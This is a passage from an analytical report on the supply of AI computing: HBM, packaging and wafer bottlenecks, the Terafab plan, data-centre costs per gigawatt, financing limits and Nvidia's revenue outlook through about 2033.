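The headline also describes only what happens after OpenAI reaches 250 gigawatts. The company would first have to acquire the 87 million GB300s or their equivalent, which would need electricity equal to about half of Europe's record peak load, according to Colvin (2025) in Fortune.

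### Will better chips make the targets unnecessary?

Chips keep getting more efficient, so perhaps OpenAI will never need 250 gigawatts. The argument is stronger than it first appears. Nvidia's A100 first shipped in June 2020 and Rubin in autumn 2026, and over that time the computing power of one gigawatt rose about sevenfold, or 37% a year. If that continued until 2033, a gigawatt of new chips would do about nine times as much computing as a gigawatt of 2026's chips:

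$$1.37^7 \approx 9 \qquad\qquad \frac{250\ \text{GW}}{9} \approx 28\ \text{GW}$$

About 28 gigawatts in 2033 could then provide as much computing as 250 gigawatts would today. If Altman's figure refers to a fixed amount of computing, better chips would close most of the gap without new factories.

So far, however, AI companies have used better chips to do more computing rather than to use less power. The chips sold in 2026 have about 40% more computing power per gigawatt than those sold in 2024, but running them all takes almost four times as much power. Total spending has also risen steeply, because the computing power sold has grown 2.3-fold a year, while chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI.

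Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether greater efficiency increases power use depends on how strongly demand responds. If chips become twice as efficient, total power use rises only if companies respond by doing more than twice as much computing.

Demand seems to be responding strongly at present. In a June 2026 analysis, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Rising rental prices also suggest strong demand, since prices would normally fall if efficiency gains were outpacing it.

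This evidence covers only a few years in which AI models improved very quickly and investors were willing to pay for expansion. It suggests that efficiency gains won't undermine the 30-gigawatt target, because OpenAI needs that capacity within four years and has signed contracts for much of it. The evidence is a much weaker guide to 2033. Whether OpenAI still wants 250 gigawatts by then will depend on whether additional computing is worth its cost, and nobody has good evidence on that.

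Better chips matter more for a target stated in computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI wanted the equivalent of 50 million H100s by 2030, slightly more than all the AI chips sold so far, and estimates that this would need about 5 gigawatts. Rubin chips would need about 26 gigawatts to provide the same computing power. Doing it with 5 gigawatts would take chips more than five times as efficient as Rubin, which would not arrive until about 2032 if efficiency improves by 37% a year. xAI's fleet in 2030 would also include older chips, so it would probably need several times the 5 gigawatts even if chips improve at that rate.

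## Which manufacturing steps limit output?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tightest limit on AI chip production at the end of 2026, but TSMC's advanced packaging and its 3-nanometre wafers are in short supply too. Packaging capacity should roughly double between the end of 2026 and 2028, while the largest HBM supplier expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Terafab's target of a terawatt a year would take more than six times as many advanced logic wafers as the world made in 2025.

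### The three inputs

TSMC prints an AI chip's computing dies on logic wafers, using its 3-nanometre (3 nm) or 5 nm generation of processes. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data to the computing dies. TSMC then sets the computing dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. This packaging process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is used because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections into the space.

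Every chip of a given design needs fixed amounts of all three inputs, so the scarcest one sets the total:

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{logic wafers}}{\text{logic wafers per chip}},\ \frac{\text{HBM}}{\text{HBM per chip}},\ \frac{\text{CoWoS wafers}}{\text{CoWoS wafers per chip}}\right)$$

If memory runs short, more packaging capacity adds no chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely to AI chips, so producing more AI chips usually means waiting for new capacity. But phones, PCs and networking chips use most of the world's advanced logic wafers, so an AI chip designer can get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

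### Comparing the chips made with the components supplied

Epoch AI's component model estimates how many chips each designer made in a quarter, multiplies by the amount of each component in a chip, and divides by the world's supply of that component. To estimate production, it starts from chip sales and adds chips that designers had made but not sold. It then shifts production to earlier dates, because TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold and packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale.

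For packaging, the calculation is

$$\text{CoWoS wafers} = \frac{\text{chips}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. The formula for logic wafers also includes the share of dies that work, typically 50 to 85% for advanced processes. The calculations for both logic and memory have to account for failed packages, because a packaging failure can destroy the dies and memory already attached.

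The supply figures are all estimates rather than manufacturers' counts. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer and assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the market. That gives about 3.8 million wafers worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market. For CoWoS, it uses analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. A straight line between the midpoints gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025.

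Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The quarterly version of Epoch's model, which uses different manufacturing lags and treats inventories in more detail, gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. Nvidia alone used 59% of the CoWoS and 69% of the HBM.

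### How the tightest input changed during 2025

In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used an estimated 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of the world's HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter and 97% at the end of 2025.

Part of the change came from China. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. After the controls stopped most of those sales, the American designers bought the memory instead.

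The larger cause was that new chips carry more memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes and its successor, the B300, has 288, but both need about the same amount of packaging.

Epoch AI calculates the number of packages per wafer from the size of the interposer. According to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors*, CoWoS interposers for chips such as the B200 can be up to 2,831 square millimetres, about the area of a square 53 millimetres wide. Sixteen such squares fit on a 300-millimetre wafer with 3 millimetres left unused at the edge. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older form of CoWoS at 95 to 99% and that of Blackwell's newer form a little lower, so 95% is a reasonable value for 2025. HBM cost roughly $15 a gigabyte, judging by what the B300's extra memory adds to its price.

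| If every chip were the same | Packaging supply | Chips it allows | HBM supply | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025, B200 | 125,000 wafers | 1.9 million | $6.5 billion | 2.1 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, B300 | 198,000 wafers | 3.0 million | $11.2 billion | 2.5 million |

Packaging was the tighter limit on output at the start of the year, and memory was at the end. The two limits were close enough in the first quarter that a different memory price could reverse their order. The gap between them was wider in the fourth quarter, which is consistent with reports that SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

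The four designers used an estimated 84% of CoWoS capacity in late 2025. Other designers used some of the remaining 16%, and some of that gap is probably error in the model. Industry reports also described spare capacity in the older form of CoWoS in mid-2025, while the form that Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

Memory is also the largest component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

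### How many chips could TSMC package?

The same parameters give a ceiling on output for the whole of 2025:

$$645{,}000\ \text{wafers} \times 16 \times 0.95 \approx 9.8\ \text{million packages}$$

The four designers sold about 8.6 million chips that year, based on their revenue and disclosures. Many of those chips were older or smaller designs that use less of a wafer than a Blackwell does, so the two numbers are less close than they look. Splitting the wafers by designer shows how much this matters. The Amazon figure is the four designers' 87% minus the shares of the other three.

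| Designer | CoWoS wafers in 2025 | Chips sold in 2025 | Chips sold per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 4.4 million | 12 |
| Google | 81,000 | 2.7 million | 33 |
| Amazon | about 50,000 | 1.1 million | 22 |
| AMD | 55,000 | 0.4 million | 7 |

Nvidia and AMD sold fewer chips per wafer than the 16 that fit, even though some of Nvidia's were Hoppers, which are smaller. Both companies made many chips in 2025 that they didn't sell that year. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December. The US ban on H20 exports had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold chips, some of which TSMC had packaged in late 2024. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia also held finished and part-finished products valued at $17.6 billion, based on production cost. Export controls also blocked sales of AMD chips, and its MI325X sold less well than expected.

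A count based on revenue therefore understates how many chips the factories made in 2025, perhaps by well over a million. Some of the uncounted chips will appear in 2026 sales, and some may never be sold.

In 2026, the packaging limit rises well above sales. If TSMC reaches 130,000 wafers a month by December, it could process about 1.09 million wafers for chips sold in 2026, allowing for the eight-week lag. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98% in May, so those wafers could be enough for 17 million Blackwell-size packages. The four designers are on course to sell about 11.5 million chips.

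Idle lines are an unlikely explanation, because TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Other customers use some of the capacity, and if most of the new lines opened late in the year, TSMC processed fewer wafers than steady growth in capacity would imply. The capacity estimate may also be too high. If TSMC ends the year at 90,000 wafers a month, the ceiling is about 14 million, which fits the sales figures better.

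### How fast packaging is growing

Estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 have risen. Epoch AI's sources gave a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying DIGITIMES, reported that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000. It gave a 2027 target of about 200,000, which it described as a low mark. Optimists in the market, it added, hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report, puts capacity at 260,000 by 2028.

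Newer chips will take up more of each wafer. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. The B200's interposer is about 3.3 reticles. An analyst's early forecast put Rubin's at about 4, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025*. At that size, about 12 would fit on a wafer.

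The table converts each monthly figure into chips a year, assuming a 98% yield and that all the capacity goes to one type of chip.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Blackwell-size chips a year | Rubin-size chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | 13 million | 10 million |
| End of 2026, low estimate | 90,000 | 17 million | 13 million |
| End of 2026, high estimate | 130,000 | 24 million | 18 million |
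| 2027 | 200,000 | 38 million | 28 million |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 49 million | 37 million |

These figures are the most that packaging alone would allow, and TSMC's other customers will take some of the capacity. Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that support AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

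A wafer yields fewer Rubins than GB300s, but the Rubins from one wafer need about 55 kilowatts of data-centre power, compared with 45 for the GB300s. A full switch to Rubin would therefore raise output in gigawatts by about a fifth without any new packaging lines. If TSMC went from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, its capacity would grow 41% a year in wafers and up to 56% a year in gigawatts.

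At that pace, a buyer with a quarter of the world's chips could reach 250 gigawatts by 2033, though a buyer with a tenth could not. But TSMC's reported plans cover only two of the seven years.

Packages will keep getting larger. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC aims to mass-produce packages of 9.5 reticles by 2027, with room for 12 or more HBM stacks. Only about five packages of that size fit on a wafer. If designers adopt them widely, the number of AI chips made each year could fall while total computing power keeps rising.

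#### Why packaging can expand quickly

Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TSMC could therefore order tools in early 2027 and still install some by the end of that year. But in July it had not yet decided how to divide its orders among toolmakers, who worried about delivering late.

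TSMC can also send packaging work to other companies. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the shortage has brought orders to the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and that Intel is offering its EMIB-T packaging method for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. TSMC's capacity therefore increasingly understates how many AI chips the industry can package.

Higher packaging prices won't do much to reduce demand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise that TSMC had not confirmed as of October. At Epoch AI's figure of $17,000 per wafer for the newer CoWoS, packaging costs about $1,100 per Blackwell GPU, so a 20% rise would add about $220 to a GPU that sells for around $43,000.

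### Memory

SK hynix says demand for memory will exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. The company has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term agreements with 14 large customers (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

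SK hynix benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because that encourages them to sign long contracts. But customers are acting as if they believe it. Epoch AI cites reports that some offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit, which would be hard if buyers had good alternatives.

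That quarter's growth came mainly from DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, as shipments of HBM4, the generation Rubin uses, began in earnest. AI data centres need both kinds of memory, and both are made from DRAM, so a shortage of ordinary memory gives manufacturers a reason not to move all their production to HBM.

SK hynix plans to bring its new M15X factory to full output by the end of 2026, mainly to make more HBM4. The first phase of its Yongin complex should begin full-scale operation in 2027. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company brought the Yongin timeline forward by 12 years in June, but warned that even this would not meet projected demand.

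Factories that aren't yet under construction probably won't add output before about 2029. TSMC's first factory in Arizona, for example, took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Most of the extra HBM for 2027 and 2028 has to come from factories already under construction or from existing lines that now make other memory. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports, citing industry sources, that manufacturers had largely finished allocating their 2027 capacity by August.

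Some investors worry that chipmakers' current expansion could create an oversupply of memory by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). The industry has often overbuilt after a shortage. A glut would hurt memory makers but would remove the tightest limit on AI chip output, unless AI companies had caused it by cutting their orders.

### 3 nm wafers

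Advanced logic was the least scarce of the three inputs in 2025, partly because Nvidia's Blackwell uses the 5 nm generation. Rubin moves to 3 nm, where the four AI chip designers compete with Apple. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four combined.

This rough estimate of Rubin's wafer needs assumes that each GPU has two computing dies, each close to the largest size that one exposure can print. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer, and if two-thirds of them work, each wafer supplies 20 Rubins. Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter were equivalent to about 7.8 million GPUs a year. If all those GPUs were Rubins, they would take about 400,000 wafers a year, or 22% of the world's 3 nm output at the rate of late 2025.

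If TSMC filled 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month with Rubins, it would need about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers a year, around 80% of that same output. Expanding packaging that far without expanding 3 nm production would move the bottleneck to logic.

Production of 3 nm wafers has been growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 0.8 million in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025. For TSMC alone, SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure is slightly lower than Epoch AI's, at about 1.19 million compared with 1.28 million. But 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply in September 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The report also says that Amazon's chip unit was getting a larger allocation of 3 nm capacity.

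AI chip designers can pay more for wafers than most other buyers. A 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000, and the 20 Rubins made from it would sell for more than $800,000 at a GB300's price. A shortage is therefore likely to hit phone and PC makers first. But once AI chips use most of the 3 nm wafers, there will be few left to outbid other buyers for, and TSMC would have to build more factories to keep increasing AI chip output.

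### Terafab as a supply project

SpaceX and Tesla aim to get around these limits by making all three inputs themselves at Terafab. The site in Grimes County, Texas, would eventually have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space for logic, memory, packaging and testing, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the first phase is expected to use Intel's 14A process. Musk hopes to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2028, two years after the site was announced.

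Bernstein estimated that making a terawatt of chips a year would take 22.4 million wafers of Rubin Ultra GPUs, 2.7 million of CPUs and 15.8 million of HBM, according to 3DTested. The GPU and CPU wafers alone would be 6.6 times the world's 2025 output of 3 and 5 nm wafers.

Bernstein's GPU figure implies about 45 kilowatts of chips per wafer. Twenty Rubins rated at 2.3 kilowatts each total 46 kilowatts, so the estimate appears to count only the chips' power. Packaging the number of Rubins implied by the estimate would take about 3 million CoWoS wafers a month, roughly 12 times the capacity TSMC reportedly plans for 2028.

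#### The machines it would need

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to Live in the Future, a blog citing Reuters, ASML made 48 of the machines in 2025 and aims for 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. It could make at most about 90 a year in its existing buildings, though JPMorgan puts the limit at 110.

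Estimates of how many wafers one machine can handle differ by more than a factor of three. An old rule of thumb from SemiAnalysis is that 10 machines can support about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, or about 1,500 per machine. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Factory to Rule Them All* (2026) gives about 20 machines for a factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month, or about 5,000 per machine.

| | At 1,500 wafers a month per machine | At 5,000 wafers a month per machine |
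|---|---|---|
| EUV machines for a terawatt of logic | about 1,400 | about 420 |
| Years of ASML output at 90 machines a year | 15 | 5 |

Even at the lower estimate, Terafab would need everything ASML could make for nearly five years, leaving nothing for TSMC, Samsung or the memory makers. That estimate excludes the machines Terafab would need to make its own memory. ASML could build more factories, but its specialised suppliers would have to expand as well.

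#### What the first phase could produce

The initial aim for Elon Musk's Texas chip factory is 100,000 wafers a month, 24/7 Wall St. reports, but the announced money wouldn't pay for that. Bernstein put the cost of a full terawatt at $5 trillion or more. At the same cost per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would cost about $150 billion. The first phase is $16.8 billion, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment* puts the possible total at $119 billion.

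Scaling Bernstein's range of $5 trillion to $13 trillion down to these budgets gives a better idea of what Terafab might add:

| Investment | Chips a year, by chip power | Compared with world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 1.3–3.4 GW | 9–22% |
| $119 billion | 9–24 GW | 60–160% |
| $5–13 trillion | 1,000 GW | about 65 times |

This assumes that a small project costs as much per wafer as a huge one, which probably overstates what the first phase could produce. According to Tom's Hardware, $20 billion would barely pay for one factory using much older 7 nm technology. Still, if Terafab spent $119 billion and worked, it would be a major new supplier, even though it would produce only 1 or 2% of its target.

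#### The doubts and the replies

Bernstein estimates that making a terawatt of chips a year would need between 142 and 358 factories. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* questions whether anyone could raise the money and build more than 150 in a few years. In *Terafab*, former ASML engineer fernandovd calls the ambition thrilling but doubts that it is practical.

Memory may be even harder to secure than logic. Intel can supply a logic process, but only three companies make HBM for the leading AI chips. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) calls memory the key question and considers two ways to get it: partnering with one of the three or developing it in-house. A partner would have to divert capacity from customers who have already booked it. Developing it in-house would mean learning a process that the existing makers find difficult.

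SpaceX's main reply is that it has little choice. It expects its demand and Tesla's to exceed a terawatt of chip power, and says its existing suppliers would have to expand to meet it. Musk has said the world now produces about 2% of what his companies will need, which is close to the actual figure, since this year's output of 15 gigawatts is 1.5% of a terawatt. The companies would also be their own customers, so Terafab wouldn't have to win outside orders to fill its production lines.

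SpaceX also argues that putting logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site would let engineers test and improve designs faster. That is plausible, since most chips now pass through several companies' factories before they are finished. But faster design work wouldn't reduce the number of EUV machines needed to print a given number of wafers.

Terafab's schedule also allows only two years from announcing a site to volume production. That would be much faster than TSMC managed in Arizona, even though TSMC was using a process it already ran in Taiwan. If Terafab starts in 2028, its first phase would add at most a few gigawatts of chips a year, while TSMC's reported packaging plans for 2027 and 2028 would add capacity for tens of gigawatts.

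## Can money and electricity keep pace with chip output?

OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would cost roughly $1 trillion to $1.8 trillion to build, which is one to two years of the world's AI capital spending at the 2026 rate. Altman's 250 gigawatts would cost $9 trillion to $15 trillion. Late buildings and grid connections have delayed some companies' use of their chips, but worldwide, chips were probably still scarcer than data center space with power at the end of 2026. Money looks like the harder limit from about 2028.

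### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It started from the cost of a rack of 72 GB200s, which it put at $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the infrastructure around it.

| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Share of cost | Cost |
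|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| CPUs and storage | 4–4.5% | $1.5 billion |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | close to a third | about $11 billion |
| Everything else | the remainder | about $4 billion |

Google's recent spending divides similarly. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its technical investment went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

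Nvidia's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating later chips, which will cost more per rack. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel gave a higher estimate in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said that the usual $40 billion to $50 billion covers only the servers and networking.

Actual spending fits the lower figure better. AI capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) is close to $1 trillion in 2026, and the chips sold this year need about 31 gigawatts, so the cost is about $32 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is rough because some of the money is for buildings that will open later. But Patel's own totals also imply a lower cost per gigawatt than he said. He expects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029 and at least 240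 gigawatts of new capacity from 2026 to 2029, or at most $46 billion per gigawatt, including buildings.

| Target | At $35 billion per GW | At $50 billion | At $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | $1.05 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 250 GW | $8.75 trillion | $12.5 trillion | $15 trillion |

OpenAI won't pay most of this up front, because it rents. Patel puts the usual rent at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, which would leave the landlord a reasonable margin. Epoch AI's estimate rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

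These rents allow a check on OpenAI's budget. If the company grows steadily from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 at the end of 2030, it will use about 56 gigawatt-years of capacity along the way:

$$56 \times \$10\text{–}15\ \text{billion} \approx \$560\text{–}840\ \text{billion}$$

Adding the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 gives a total of $610 billion to $890 billion. OpenAI's July plan to spend $750 billion by 2030 falls within that range, so its budget is consistent with its 30-gigawatt target.

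No published budget comes close to paying for 250 gigawatts. At the same rents, that much capacity would cost $2.5 trillion to $3.75 trillion a year, about a tenth of current US GDP.

### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have paid for much of the expansion. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

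Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from search, advertising and cloud computing, but they can now barely do so. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in that quarter.

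Further growth therefore depends more on borrowing. Of the $11 trillion in Patel's model, about $5 trillion is debt. He expects borrowing on that scale to raise interest rates for everyone, and guesses that Meta might pay 8%, up from the 5 to 6% it paid recently.

### Will the leading developers run out of room to grow?

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the fast growth of the leading AI developers has a built-in limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. While their share is small, they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger part of what it makes. If their computing power grows by a factor *a* each year and the world's by *b*, their share after *n* years is

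$$\text{share}_n = \text{share}_0 \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

The share can't exceed 100%, so eventually the developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. You calculated that growing fourfold a year from then on would require more than doubling capital spending every year, even with better chips.

The size of that increase depends on how much more computing each dollar buys. In 2025, spending by the large cloud companies rose about 70% and the computing power installed was 2.7 times the previous year's, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much. If that rate continues, fourfold growth requires spending to rise 2.5-fold a year. If computing per dollar improves at its long-run rate of 30% a year, spending has to triple each year.

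If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about $16 trillion in 2030, or roughly 14% of the world's present economic output. Under this analysis, that could happen only if AI had greatly accelerated economic growth by then. Progress wouldn't necessarily stop otherwise, since even flat spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

#### Testing the premises

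You's illustration had the world's computing power tripling each year. On the 2.5-fold path for chip output, it grew about 2.45-fold in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing fourfold a year from an 18% share, this slower growth in the world total would bring them to 80% by the end of 2028, about two years sooner than in his example.

Estimates of the current share differ. Patel estimates that the two companies are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the major frontier labs account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Both figures may be right. Anthropic relies heavily on TPUs and Trainium chips, which Nvidia's sales don't include, and Kress may not have counted chips that cloud companies buy and rent to the labs.

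The fourfold growth rate is the weakest premise, at least for OpenAI. Its target of going from 5 gigawatts to 30 in four years means growing 57% a year. Even if each gigawatt does 37% more computing every year, OpenAI's computing power would grow only about 2.1-fold a year, so its share of the world's chips would probably fall. Either OpenAI will stop well short of You's limit, or its 30-gigawatt target is already out of date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel (no relation), noted that tripling every year would give each lab more than 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel thought that would be difficult.

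#### The case that the labs can pay

Patel's best argument against a financial limit is that the leading labs earn far more from a chip than anyone else does. He says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt used to serve customers, several times the usual rent. The labs can therefore outbid other users, and their profits could pay for new capacity. By his account, SpaceX has already rented chips to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, which is some evidence of this.

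If the labs outbid other users, they reach the limit sooner because they use up the remaining chips. To get past it, they would have to pay for extra production. Patel says they use about 40% of their computing power to serve customers and the rest for research and training, so annual revenue of $50 million per megawatt serving customers averages about $20 million per megawatt across the whole fleet. Building another megawatt costs $35 million to $60 million. Even if the labs had no other costs, a year's revenue wouldn't pay for doubling their capacity, let alone quadrupling their computing power at You's rates.

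Patel expects revenue to keep rising, perhaps to $70 million or $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, averaged across the whole company. At that level, a year's revenue would pay for doubling the labs' capacity, if they had no other costs. Quadrupling their computing power would usually cost more than a year's revenue. Even if new chips do 37% more computing per gigawatt, the labs would need nearly two new megawatts for every existing one, at a cost of $67 million to $115 million. Patel accepts that the labs can't yet fund the expansion themselves. He expects them to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when capital spending across the industry will be around $2 trillion.

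That $2 trillion is twice You's starting point for the same year. If Patel is right, investors are willing to pay for at least one more doubling than You assumed, which would delay the financial limit by about a year but not remove it.

### What Nvidia's outlook shows

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. That implied about $100 billion more revenue than analysts expected, according to Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November, and its CFO, Colette Kress, repeated the new figure on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

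*Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the forecast describes what Nvidia thinks it can get made. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026). When Nvidia raised the figure, it credited both stronger demand and more help from suppliers.

Revenue growth isn't chip growth, though. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Suppose that it sold only GB300s at $43,000 this year and only Rubins next year, with 75% more revenue:

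| Price of a Rubin | Change in GPUs sold | Change in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $64,000 | +18% | +90% |
| $77,000 | −2% | +60% |

A 20% price rise would therefore eliminate all the growth in the number of GPUs and a third of the growth in gigawatts. Nvidia's actual sales will be less neatly divided between chip generations, because it is already selling Rubins and will keep selling some Blackwells.

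Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments at the end of October. Its revenue should be about $420 billion this fiscal year, and growth of 75% would bring that to about $740 billion next year. At a gross margin of 75%, the products sold next year would cost around $185 billion to make. The commitments therefore equal about two years of production costs at that rate.

Some of the capacity Nvidia is securing will arrive too late for fiscal 2028. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chip packages sit, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Nvidia's target date for that capacity is the third quarter of 2028, months after the fiscal year ends.

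Commitments on this scale are better evidence than a forecast alone, because Nvidia could lose a lot of money if demand fell. But they don't show that its customers will have the cash or the electricity. If the four big spenders raise their capital spending to $1 trillion in 2027, it will grow by only about 37%. For Nvidia to grow 75%, they would have to spend a larger share of their budgets with Nvidia, or other buyers would have to increase their spending much faster.

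Kress also pointed to the cloud industry's backlog of signed but undelivered business, which grew from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in roughly three months. This backlog will become revenue only if the customers can pay. Anthropic alone has reported about $900 billion of purchase and lease obligations, so much of the backlog may depend on a few young companies continuing to grow.

### Chips waiting for power

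The best-known evidence that chips have waited for electricity comes from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an autumn 2025 interview that his problem was a lack of powered buildings and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. That November, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late delivering a data centre.

The problem persisted a year later. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, and blamed delays in capacity from outside suppliers. But the cut was only 3% of its planned spending, and the other three companies kept their plans or raised the low end of their planned ranges.

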